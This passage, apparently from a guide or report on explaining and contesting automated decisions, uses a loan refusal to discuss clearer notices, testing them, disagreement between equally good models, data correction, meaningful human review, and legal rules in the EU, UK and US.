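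Familiar-looking numbers can mislead people. In another experiment, the FCA found that participants understood a loan's annual percentage rate poorly but still used it to judge which product cost less overall. Cohen's participants rated probabilities as the clearest form of help with visual puzzles, but probabilities did not significantly improve their accuracy on those puzzles. On the law school questions, people did no better with probabilities than with the AI's answer alone. A lender that writes "67%" should therefore say what the figure counts and what the lender compares it with.

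Readers may also need the reasons for a rule. Górski, Kolářová and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that affected people need justifications as well as descriptions of the system.

There is less evidence on order, examples and detail on request. Belton and colleagues listed the features in the same order for everyone, so their results do not show what should come first. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 articles on user studies and noted that static explanations are still the most common. Letting people open more detail or ask questions seems sensible, since no letter can cover everything, but its effect on understanding needs testing. Chen's finding about hearings concerns perceived fairness, so it does not show that people who ask questions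 understand more.

### Ana's notice, rewritten

Ana's lender might first write:

> We cannot offer you a loan. Our credit model uses logistic regression to estimate the probability of repayment from your income, credit utilisation and delinquency history. Your probability was 67%, and we require at least 80%. The model has been extensively validated, so you can be confident in this outcome.

The facts about the model are correct, but Ana can't find the missed payment in this notice. A better version would be:

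> We have refused your loan application. We used your income (€40,000 a year, from your payslips), the share of your card limit that you use (70%, from your card statements) and your missed payments (one, from your credit record). In our experience, people with lower incomes, high card use or missed payments are less likely to repay. Our computer model estimates that 67 of every 100 applicants with your figures would repay, and we lend when the estimate is at least 80. We would have approved your application if you had not missed the payment, if you had used 35% of your card limit, or if your income had been €54,000. Our decision may be wrong if any of these figures is wrong. The model also did not consider your savings or how long you have had your job. If something is wrong or missing, please call Marta Klein on the number below. She can answer your questions and change the decision.

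The experiments support these changes to different degrees:

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The notice shows each figure and its source. | Over 90% of Belton and colleagues' participants caught a wrong entry that they could check. They did not test the effect of naming the source separately. |
| It mentions information that the model ignored. | People in the same experiment caught omissions more often when they saw all the available data. Nobody there tested a sentence like the one in Ana's notice. |
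| It drops the praise for the model. | Marusich and colleagues found that persuasive explanations did not improve accuracy. |
| It says what could make the decision wrong. | Arguments on both sides helped in Palod and colleagues' small study, where the task was to judge exam answers. |
| It explains the 67%. | The FCA's finding on interest rates shows that people can rely on a percentage they misunderstand. This is indirect evidence for the new wording. |
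| It gives reasons for the factors. | Kolářová and Schmude argue for this on principle. |
| It offers a person to talk to. | Chen and colleagues found that a hearing made AI judges seem fairer. |

The new notice still states the lender's threshold of 80, because without it Ana could not understand why an estimate of 67 led to a refusal. Belton's results suggest that stating the threshold could draw her attention to the rule and away from whether it is sensible. The sentences about wrong figures and missing information are meant to counter this effect, and the lender should test whether they do.

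### How to test a notice

The lender can start by testing the notice on about ten people who resemble its applicants, including some who find official letters difficult. Each person reads it and explains in their own words what happened and what they could do next. If a sentence confuses one reader in five, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that it will confuse at least one of the ten. Employees who know the model are poor test readers because they can fill in what the notice leaves out.

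After revising the notice, the lender can compare versions in an experiment. It should assign readers to versions at random and give everyone an applicant's true details. Some should get a notice with a planted mistake, such as someone else's missed payment, and others a correct one. Each of the four outcomes then needs its own measure:

- **Understanding:** questions with right answers, such as which figures the lender used and which single change would have led to an approval.
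- **Catching errors:** whether the reader challenges the decision, and what she thinks is wrong with it.
- **Feeling fairly treated:** ratings of respect and fairness, which the lender should collect last so that they don't influence the other answers.
- **Acting:** what the reader would do next, and whether she can find out from the notice how to do it.

Asking people to rate an explanation cannot replace testing their understanding with questions that have right answers. In Belton's experiment, 92% of the people who saw the list of data called the information helpful, but only 46% correctly identified how the lender used the algorithm.

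For catching errors, a useful measure is

challenge gap = share of mistaken decisions challenged − share of correct decisions challenged

Both shares should be calculated from refusals. When Belton's algorithm ignored a high income, the gap was 51 − 6 = 45 percentage points for people who saw the list of data, and 31 − 7 = 24 for those who saw the factors and the exact rule. A notice that lowers both shares equally discourages challenges without helping anyone recognise a mistake, and the gap stays the same.

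Detecting a small improvement takes many readers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in correct answers, at the usual 5% significance level, the lender needs about 290 readers for each version. Belton and colleagues ran a pre-test to plan their sample, in which participants judged 87.5% of the decisions correctly, according to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025).

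UK rules require financial firms, where appropriate, to test and monitor what they send to consumers. FCA staff write in a note on language models that a variety of testing methods can help firms understand the outcomes their customers get. Once the notice is in use, Ana's lender can record the questions people ask about it and call a sample of those who did not respond. If several of them noticed a wrong figure but assumed nobody would correct it, the lender needs to change the notice, even if the test readers understood all of it.

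## What to provide when a full explanation is not possible

Suppose Ana's lender replaces its formula with a black box. She may still suspect a mistake, but to get the refusal overturned, she needs evidence that this particular decision is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues found that common explanation methods do not provide such evidence, but that other information can, much of it available without examining the model's inner workings.

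### What counts as a wrong decision

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision-maker's own standards. Ana's lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and its 80% threshold sets how much risk it accepts. By these standards, a refusal is wrong about Ana if she would have repaid, and the paper calls such a decision normatively contestable. A refusal can also be wrong about her data, if at least 80% of people with her three values repay and a perfect model would therefore have approved her. The paper calls this kind of decision epistemically contestable.

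Most disputes never reach a court, so it helps that Ana can appeal to aims the lender already has. But the approach leaves out complaints about the standards themselves, such as Kyle Behm's objection that a personality test should not count for certain jobs, or an objection to the 80% threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can also contest decisions on such ethical grounds, but they don't analyse those grounds.

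### Why explanations and common sense are not enough

Some legal scholars hope that people can find errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. If Ana learned that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, she would reasonably suspect that something was wrong with the model.

Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea on counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, a method from the inventors of LIME. An anchor is a rule that is enough to fix the model's result for nearly all similar cases, such as "refuse anyone with a low account balance who wants a loan for more than 31 months". Its precision is the share of similar cases meeting the rule that get the same result. The paper proves what follows when each kind of explanation conflicts with a common-sense rule, assuming that the rule is correct:

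| Common-sense rule | Conflicting explanation | What the conflict proves |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar people should get the same decision. | A counterfactual shows that a tiny change would have reversed the result. | Some decision in or near this case is wrong. |
| A higher income should not lower the estimated chance of repaying. | LIME gives income a negative weight and fits the model closely. | Some probability estimate near this case is wrong. |
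| Certain facts are enough for an approval. | An anchor shows that other facts are enough for a refusal, and many similar cases meet both rules. | Some decision near this case is wrong. |

An invented example from the paper shows why this falls short. A lender knows only one number about each applicant, x, which is her true chance of repaying. It should approve applicants whose chance is above 50%, but its faulty model estimates that chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 is refused and learns that she would have been approved at 0.26. Two people this similar should get the same decision, so she has found an error, but the error is the approval at 0.26. The lender was right to refuse her, because her chance of repaying is 20%.

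The same problem arises with real data. Using records of 1,000 German borrowers, the researchers deliberately trained a decision tree to fit its training data too closely. It refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. The tree was right in only 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. The inconsistency is good evidence against the tree, but it doesn't show whether this applicant would have repaid.

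Common sense can also be wrong. A lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and very high incomes sometimes come from unstable self-employment.

The paper understates what a conflict with an anchor can prove. If certain facts are enough for an approval and the refused applicant meets them, then her own refusal is wrong. The paper's counterexample does not address this case, because the common-sense rule does not cover the person in it. In practice the difference is small, because few such rules hold without exception; large debts, for example, can outweigh even a very high salary.

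In Huang and Grote's terms, a conflict between an explanation and common sense may be enough to trigger a review, but it is seldom enough to overturn the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence for overturning a decision: disagreement between equally good models, wrong data, and relevant facts missing from the model's inputs.

### When equally good models disagree

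Developers make many choices when they build a model, some based on knowledge of the subject, such as which type of model to use, and some arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the training. Different choices can lead to models that are equally accurate overall but give different results for the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

Suppose Ana's lender builds ten equally good models and four of them would approve her. If approval is the right result for someone with her data, the other six models are wrong about her. If refusal is right, the four are wrong. At least 40% of the models therefore misjudge her data. Freiesleben and colleagues state this generally:

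chance that a model misjudges her data ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that refuse)

This assumes that the lender's data about her is correct and that the ten models are a random sample of the models the lender's development process could have produced. It also assumes that the lender has no good reason to think the model it used is better than the others.

The 40% is the chance that a randomly chosen model misjudges Ana, not the chance that her refusal is wrong. If fewer than 80% of people with her data repay, her refusal is right and the four models that would approve her are wrong. The disagreement shows that the lender's methods can't settle her case reliably. That gives the lender a strong reason to review the refusal, but only a weak one to reverse it.

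Ten models also give only a rough estimate. If four out of ten approve her, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. If 80 out of 200 approve her, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) calls the smaller of the two shares the conflict ratio. It is 0 if all models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. Ana's is 0.4. An organisation can calculate the ratio for a new applicant without knowing how her case will turn out.

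The estimated conflict ratio depends on how the organisation builds the models. In a test with artificial data, half of the cases came from a region where the data gave no basis for deciding either way, so their true conflict ratio was 0.5. When the researchers trained 10,000 models on the same 8,000 examples, the models agreed far too often. With only 200 models, each trained on a different random sample of 800 examples, the estimates came close to the true values. In tests on US employment data, models that all had the same training data also showed too little conflict.

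However, Frohnapfel and colleagues counted models as comparable if their accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the best. In the employment test, a model that was right 68% of the time could count as comparable to one that was right 78% of the time. A lender that used such a loose standard would overstate the conflict, because some of the models that gave different decisions would be less accurate.

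The reason for a disagreement also matters. If the ten estimates of Ana's chance of repaying run from 77% to 82%, she is a borderline case. If they run from 40% to 95%, the lender can learn little about people like her from its data, and it should find out more before it decides.

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that conflict ratios could help companies comply with the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons". This duty applies to credit scoring from December 2027. The mention of groups weakens the argument, because a provider could report accuracy only by age or sex. The information goes to authorities and deployers, so Ana would see it only if her lender passed it on.

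Equally good models sometimes disagree only a little. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. They built readable models of similar accuracy from data on about 17,500 releases. These models agreed about individual inmates much more often than the theoretical worst case would suggest. An organisation therefore has to measure how much equally good models disagree in its own system.

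When the models disagreed about an inmate, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk level that any of them assigned. This gives the inmate the benefit of the doubt, but it can only lower risk levels, so some people who go on to reoffend will also be given a lower level. Adding models makes a lower level more likely. If each model independently had a 5% chance of favouring a particular inmate, the chance that at least one would do so is 40% with ten models and 99% with a hundred, so the prison service would have to fix the set of models in advance.

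A lender that breaks even at 80% would probably lose money if it approved everyone a single model approves. It could more reasonably have an employee decide these cases.

### When the data is wrong

If the missed payment on Ana's file belongs to someone else, the lender would have approved her without it, since her z would be 1.6. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that the lender can hardly object, because it would have to argue that its own model is unreliable. This makes wrong data the strongest of the three grounds. Ana can prove the error with a document, and the lender can check its effect by rerunning the model, even if the model is a black box.

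Correcting an error helps Ana only if it changes the result. If the lender recorded her card use as 70% when it was 60%, the correction raises her z to 0.9, still below the 1.386 she needs. If it also recorded her income as €40,000 when she earned €50,000, correcting only the income raises her z to 1.2, which is also too low, but correcting both errors raises it to 1.4, and she qualifies. The lender should therefore correct every error before it runs the model again, and Ana should check all of her data even after finding one mistake.

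Data can also be out of date. Catalan prison staff are supposed to assess inmates with RisCanvi every six months, but Singh and Castillo found longer gaps in most inmates' records. An inmate who has finished a training course since the last assessment needs to know the date of that assessment as well as its contents.

### Facts the model never considered

A person can take account of new facts that fall outside a model's fixed set of features. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence if it would change the decision. In their example, a student whom a professor accuses of cheating can show dated drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history.

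Ana's odds of repaying are 2 to 1 and would have to roughly double, to 4 to 1. Suppose she has €15,000 in savings, which the model does not consider. The lender looks at past borrowers with similar incomes, card use and payment records, and finds that 30% of those who repaid had savings like hers, compared with 12% of those who defaulted. This multiplies her odds by 30 / 12 = 2.5, which gives about 5 to 1, or an 83% chance of repaying.

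Lenders will rarely have such figures. If Ana explains that she missed the payment because she was in hospital, an employee has to judge how much that matters. Ana then has to argue her own case, and the outcome depends on negotiation. Some mistakes will remain whatever she submits, because nobody can show in advance that an applicant will win the lottery and repay the loan.

The argument for considering such facts is that decisions should rest on all the available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that perfect models make no more wrong decisions, on average, when they have more features. They state this for any decision threshold, but the result is guaranteed only at 50%. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. It sees 1,000 applicants who look identical, 85% of whom will repay, so it approves them all, and 150 default. A new fact then splits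 them into 500 people with a 79% chance of repaying and 500 with a 91% chance. The lender now refuses the first group, including 395 people who would have repaid, and approves the second, of whom 45 default. Wrong decisions rise from 150 to 440.

The lender is still better off. If a default costs four times the profit on a good loan, the cost of the lender's errors falls from 600 to 575 times that profit. More evidence therefore helps the lender, but it can also lead to many more refusals of people who would have repaid. The proof also depends on the lender having the new fact about everyone, whereas people will mostly send in facts that help them. Neither point is a reason to ignore Ana's savings, but a lender should not assume that collecting more data about every applicant will make its decisions fairer.

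### Costs and unwilling decision-makers

Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that these measures could be expensive. An organisation would have to train many models that all meet the same fairness standards, and answer everyone who sends in new facts. What-if access, which they also recommend, could expose trade secrets. But they argue that the right to contest a decision means little without such information, and that people may already have a legal claim to it under the GDPR.

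That legal argument is stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. People already have a clear right to a copy of their data and, when a decision is solely automated, a clear right to express their point of view, which should include presenting new facts. The claim that people are entitled to conflict ratios rests largely on the idea that a right to an explanation includes being told about the uncertainty in one's own case, and on a non-binding recital about minimising errors.

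The effort required also differs. Ana's lender could train 200 versions of a three-feature formula in seconds. An employer that uses a commercial language model can't retrain it and would depend on the supplier. Checking data takes comparatively little effort. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that organisations give new facts the most attention where the model performs poorly or the case is uncertain.

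The bigger weakness is that the argument assumes the decision-maker wants to be right, which may not be true of an insurer that saves money on every claim it refuses. Such an insurer could make its models appear to agree by training them all on the same data, a practice that Frohnapfel and colleagues found hides much of the conflict between models. It could also declare every new fact insufficient. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence in such cases and who should mediate.

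A regulator or auditor could at least set the method for building the comparison models, so that the insurer can't choose whichever method suits it. Errors in the data are harder for the insurer to dismiss, because a bank statement or court record exists independently of the insurer.

### What an organisation can provide without opening the model

In its 2019 ethics guidelines, the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular result. For these "black box" cases, it instead recommended traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do.

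In the UK, the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute distinguish six types of explanation:

- **Rationale:** the reasons for the decision.
- **Responsibility:** who developed and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
- **Data:** which data the organisation used in this decision, and where it came from.
- **Fairness:** what the organisation did to avoid bias, and how it treated similar people.
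- **Safety and performance:** how accurate and reliable the system is.
- **Impact:** what the decision means for the person and for society.

Only the rationale requires knowing how the model turned this person's data into a result, so an organisation that uses a black-box model can still provide most of the other five.

**Data and roles.** Ana's rewritten notice gave the values and their sources, but the person also needs their dates. If the output puts her in a category, the organisation may need to explain that too. The ICO gives the example of a fraud system that measures how far someone's transactions differ from other people's. The organisation should also say what the system did and what employees did, including whether anyone looked at the case before the decision took effect.

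The organisation should provide **error rates for similar cases**, because overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a bank has 100,000 accounts, 1,000 of which criminals use for fraud. Its system flags 900 of these and 990 honest ones. It is right about 98.9% of all accounts, but 52% of the customers it flags have done nothing wrong. If the bank freezes a flagged customer's account, that customer needs the second figure. Some organisations can't calculate this error rate. Ana's lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it should say that it doesn't know how many of its refusals are mistaken.

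**Uncertainty.** The ICO asks organisations to show clearly how uncertain their results are. Ana's lender could write, "We compared ten equally accurate models, and four of them would have approved you." That sentence is easier to understand than a conflict ratio of 0.4, and it gives her a reason to ask for a review.

**Records.** To reconstruct a case, an organisation has to keep details that companies often fail to log, such as the model version and the threshold, along with any changes an employee made. If it uses conflict ratios, it should also keep the comparison models. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on solely automated decisions with significant effects, recommends an audit trail that shows the key decision points and the factors considered at each. It suggests that a loan applicant may need to know which data the lender processed, what period the data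 covered and which risk factors the system identified.

**Repeatability.** The 2020 edition of Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework* suggests that when organisations can't explain how a model works, they document whether it gives the same result in the same situation. If a language model rejects the same CV in 14 of 20 runs and accepts it in 6, the applicant's result depended partly on chance. A repeatable result can still be wrong. Ana's formula, for example, will refuse her every time as long as someone else's missed payment is on her file.

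An independent audit can reveal problems that no single case would show. A 2024 external audit of RisCanvi found that it missed many people who went on to reoffend, and that the share of people it wrongly rated as high-risk differed significantly between foreigners and Spanish nationals. This gives inmates in the group with more false alarms a reason to ask for a closer look, though it does not prove that any one rating is wrong.

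An auditor may be able to work from the organisation's records alone, using the method developed by Rawal and colleagues. In a test on court rulings, the passages the method marked as important matched human annotations slightly better than SHAP's and clearly better than LIME's. But the passages that look relevant to people are not necessarily the ones the system relied on.

### The status of the UK guidance

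The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute set out the six types of explanation in *Explaining decisions made with AI* in 2020. The guidance was never legally binding, and it now carries a notice that it is under review because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the law.

The ICO published its draft on automated decisions in March 2026. Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the draft will inform a statutory code of practice on AI. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

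The draft is stricter than the older advice in requiring organisations to understand the rules or factors behind a solely automated decision well enough to explain the actual decision. Repeating a general description from a privacy notice is not enough. The section on safeguards makes no exception for black boxes. If the final version keeps this wording, a UK lender could offer the substitutes above alongside its reasons but not in place of them. The same is true under the CJEU's standard in the EU and US rules on refusing credit.

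### Matching the substitute to the cause

What an organisation should provide depends on why it cannot explain the decision:

| Why the explanation is incomplete | What the organisation can provide | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model is too complex. | The data, tested changes to this case, error rates and the degree of conflict between models | How the model combined all the data |
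| A supplier controls the model. | The data it sent, the result it received, how it used that result, and the supplier's name and test results | Whatever the supplier won't disclose |
| It kept no adequate record. | An admission of this, and a new decision based on current data | Why the original decision came out as it did |
| It wants to keep the reasons secret. | The data, the type of check, error rates, and full details to an authority or court | The protected details |

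Missing records are the hardest to make up for. If a lender no longer has the model that refused Ana, running her data through the new one shows only what it would decide now. The lender should not present that result as an explanation of the old refusal. A new decision may still give her what she wants, but it won't help her claim compensation for the original mistake.

### Saying what is not known

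An organisation should separate what it doesn't know from what it won't disclose. "Our algorithm is too complex to explain" is misleading if the real obstacle is a contract with a supplier. Suppose the bank in the fraud example freezes a customer's account. It could write:

> We froze your account on 4 May because our fraud-detection system flagged the three transfers listed below. No employee looked at them first. The system compares the amount, time and recipient of each transfer with your earlier payments. We keep some of its warning signs secret so that criminals cannot avoid them. We also do not know exactly how it combined these signs in your case, because the calculation is too complex to follow. About half of the customers it flagged last year had done nothing wrong. Please tell us what the transfers were for. Dana Okoye will read your answer and can unfreeze your account.

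The customer can't find out which pattern his transfers matched, but he can check whether he made them and send an invoice that explains them. He also knows that the bank's suspicion is weak evidence against him, because half of its suspicions are unfounded. Banks may be reluctant to disclose that figure, and some money laundering laws restrict what they can tell a customer. Where they are free to publish it, leaving it out would make the system seem more reliable than it is.

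### When a person should decide

Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend human oversight when models conflict. Ana's lender could set a limit of 0.2 on the conflict ratio and have an employee decide every case above it. To estimate the workload, the lender can use their measure δ-ambiguity, the share of people whose conflict ratio exceeds a limit δ. If this is 12% and the lender gets 1,000 applications a month, an employee has to decide 120 cases a month, which takes 60 hours at half an hour each.

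An employee who sees only Ana's three figures has no better basis for a decision than the models had. The employee needs the time and authority to ask about Ana's savings, her job security or the reason for the missed payment. Cases should also go to a person when someone disputes the data, supplies a relevant new fact or gets different results in repeated runs.

Freiesleben and colleagues question whether an organisation should automate a decision at all if it can't give people what they need to contest it. Their doubt seems justified where the decision does serious harm and the organisation can't say which data it used, reconstruct the case or give the reasons the law requires. A lender in that position can use a simpler model or have its employees decide.

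The objection is weaker when waiting for a person would cause harm. A bank may have to stop a suspicious transfer within seconds, before the money is gone. It can reasonably let a system hold the payment for a few hours and have an employee decide whether to close the account.

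## How people get clarification, human review and an appeal

Ana's rewritten notice names Marta Klein, who can answer questions and change the decision. How much this helps Ana depends on what Klein can see on her screen and what her employer lets her do. The usual route is to ask the organisation a question, then request a copy of the data, a correction and a review by a person. If that fails, an outside body, a regulator or a court may take the case. People don't have to use every step, but many outside bodies expect them to complain to the organisation first.

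### Asking a question

Suppose Ana does not recognise the missed payment. A narrow question will get her further than asking again why the lender refused her:

> I am writing about your refusal of 3 March, reference 4471. Which company reported the missed payment, and for which month? I also ask for a human review of the decision.

To answer, Klein needs the record of Ana's case, with each figure, its source and its date. Many questions stall because the letter came from an address that accepts no replies, or because the employee who answers the phone sees only the word "refused". Waiting for an answer can also use up the time for an appeal. If the lender files Ana's message as a general enquiry and takes six weeks to reply, she may miss a 30-day limit, so she is safer asking for the review in the same message.

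A vague answer can block a challenge as effectively as no answer. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, which summarises a comment that graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on draft rules in Colorado, gives the example of a job applicant who has nothing to check because she learns only that the employer considered "employment information". If she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the record, the requirement or how the employer applied it.

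### Getting the data and correcting it

If Ana asks for a copy of her data, the GDPR gives the lender one month to respond, which it can extend by two months if the request is complex. She can demand that the lender correct anything inaccurate, and ask it to stop using a disputed entry while it checks.

A wrong entry usually exists in more than one place. Klein can delete the missed payment from the lender's file, but the next lender will still get it from the credit bureau. If only the bureau corrects it, Ana's refusal stands until her lender runs the application again. She should write to both, with evidence such as a letter from the bank confirming the account was never hers. After correcting the entry, the bureau must tell the organisations it sent the wrong entry to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In the United States, a bureau normally has 30 days to investigate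 a dispute.

Cases often stall at this step because each company sends the person to the other. Colorado published draft rules in October 2026 that address this. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a company that doesn't hold the relevant data would have 15 days to list every third party that does, with instructions for contacting each. Crenshaw, who wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, considers this unworkable for companies with many suppliers. He wants them to have 45 days and to name only the company that gave them the data directly. Under his proposal, Ana would get the name of the bureau, which would be enough to start with because the bureau could tell her who had reported the payment. But someone whose data passed through several data brokers would have to make a new request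 to each.

People can also have trouble finding out how to ask. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €10 million, partly because the form for requesting data was deep in the menus of Uber's app for drivers.

The right to correction covers facts, and Colorado's new law expressly excludes opinions, predictions and scores. This is reasonable, since Ana can't demand that the lender write 90% where its model calculated 67%. But correcting a fact doesn't help her until someone recalculates the score and reconsiders the refusal. A correction also does little for a job applicant if it comes after the employer has hired someone else. Ogletree, a US law firm, notes that an earlier draft of the Colorado law, from August, would have required employers to suspend the adverse outcome where possible until they had corrected the data.

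### What makes a human review real

Once the bureau confirms the mistake, Ana sends its letter to the lender and asks for a new decision. She might get this reply:

> We have carefully reviewed your application and our decision remains unchanged.

Ana can't tell from this whether anyone opened her file. A real review would produce something closer to this:

> I reviewed your application on 24 March and had no part in the first decision. I removed the missed payment because the credit bureau confirmed that it was not yours. We now estimate that 83 of every 100 applicants with your figures would repay. We lend when that number is at least 80, so we can offer you the loan.

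To write this, the reviewer must have the authority to change the result without asking the team that made it. She also needs the case record, including the original data and the model's output, permission to accept new evidence such as the bureau's letter, and enough time to read it all. She should not be the person who refused Ana, or report to someone who would have to admit a mistake if the refusal were overturned. A small lender with no second employee who knows about credit could ask an outside reviewer, or at least have a manager check the reasoning.

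Legal definitions cover some of these conditions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines "meaningful human review" as review by a trained person who has authority to override the decision, considers the available relevant primary evidence, and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its main limitations and the principal factors behind it. The definition does not mention time, and it does not bar the person who made the original decision from reviewing it.

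Colorado's law requires human review by a trained person who has the authority to override the system and who looks at the evidence. Crenshaw mentions only the training and the authority when he objects that the state's draft rule on human review goes beyond the law. A trained manager who can override the system but approves its output without looking at the evidence would meet his version of the requirement but not the law's.

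### Reviewers who follow the system

Many reviewers defer to automated advice. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) combined the results of earlier studies, mostly from medicine, and found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26% compared with no advice.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time, and very experienced ones about 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to about 20% and 46%.

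Human review can become a formality when reviewers have too many cases to examine. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a medical file. An algorithm had flagged the claims, and the doctors signed off on the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said the process covered routine, low-cost procedures.

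There is also evidence that reviewers can catch a system's mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a US child welfare hotline where staff saw a risk score for each call. A technical fault had produced wrong scores for some families. Staff were more likely to override the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. They had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them. Access to evidence can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists had the images. But a reviewer who has only the score can't discover that it is wrong.

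In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do the supervising these policies require. He warns that promising human oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable. He proposes that agencies show that oversight works before they rely on it.

A lender can test whether seeing the model's recommendation makes its reviewers miss mistakes. Suppose it adds 40 files with known mistakes to the queue, and reviewers who see the recommendation correct 10 of them, while others who get the same files without it correct 28. The recommendation has then cut the share of mistakes caught from 70% to 25%. The lender could respond by having reviewers record their own view before they see the recommendation.

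The share of decisions that reviewers change is harder to interpret. If they change 1% of refusals, either the system is accurate or the reviewers rarely question its decisions. The planted files help to show which is true, as do records of how long each review took and which documents the reviewer opened. Thornhill asks Colorado to require records, made during the review, of what the reviewer considered.

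### The Uber case

Software deactivated the accounts of Uber drivers in France, who lost their income from Uber until they could work again. The first steps for getting these decisions explained or reviewed had failed. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, 171 drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation. The organisation took the complaints to the French data protection authority, which passed them to its Dutch counterpart, the AP, because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

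The case concerned deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The AP found that Uber's software had temporarily suspended drivers when it flagged suspected fraud or when their customer ratings were too low, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The suspected fraud included taking detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*).

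In both cases, the driver may have a good explanation, such as a closed road or a passenger who asked to stop. The software may not have this information, so a person who asked the driver before the suspension could have avoided some mistakes.

In August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest penalty under the GDPR, for making fully automated decisions about drivers and not informing them adequately. The European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has stopped the violations.

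Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Uber argues that the fraud suspensions were usually brief. Press reports differ on what it says about permanent deactivations. Stanciuc reports that Uber says it never automated one. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports that Uber says it no longer deactivates accounts permanently by automated means alone, which leaves open whether it once did. Uber says its current policies include human review and allow drivers to contest suspensions.

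The quality of such reviews also matters. In a separate case in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers in the UK and Portugal. Uber said that employees had been involved, but the court found that it had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic.

The 171 complaints suggested a practice, whereas a single complaint might have been put down to an isolated mistake. The AP could also demand internal records that Uber would not have given any driver. But the fine came more than three years after the last of these deactivations and does not compensate anyone, so drivers have to claim lost earnings separately. Even a complaint that the regulator handled quickly would have come too late for a driver who needed his account back that week.

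The EU's Platform Work Directive, a newer law, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, not just review it afterwards. The worker gets written reasons and can request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

### What current rules guarantee

In credit, a borrower in the EU can use Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive to ask for a review as well as an explanation, and the GDPR adds a right to human intervention for solely automated decisions. Other rules cover other situations:

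| Rule | Who can use it | What they can get | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (EU), Articles 17, 20 and 21 | Users whose posts or accounts an online platform restricts | Reasons, a free internal complaint, and access to an outside dispute body | The outside body's decision does not bind the platform. Articles 20 and 21 exempt small platforms. |
| Directive 2023/2673 (EU) | Consumers who buy financial services remotely from a firm that uses online tools such as chatbots | A person who explains the contract before they sign and, in justified cases, afterwards | It gives no right to have a refusal reviewed. |
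| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | People affected by a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention, and a way to contest it | It does not cover decisions in which a person was meaningfully involved. |
| Automated-decision rules (California) | Consumers about whom a larger business makes a significant decision without human involvement | Either a way to opt out of the automated decision or an appeal to a person who can overturn it | There are exceptions, including for some hiring and admissions tools. |
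| Senate Bill 26-189 (Colorado) | People who get an adverse outcome that a system materially influenced | Correction of facts, and human review | The company must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". |

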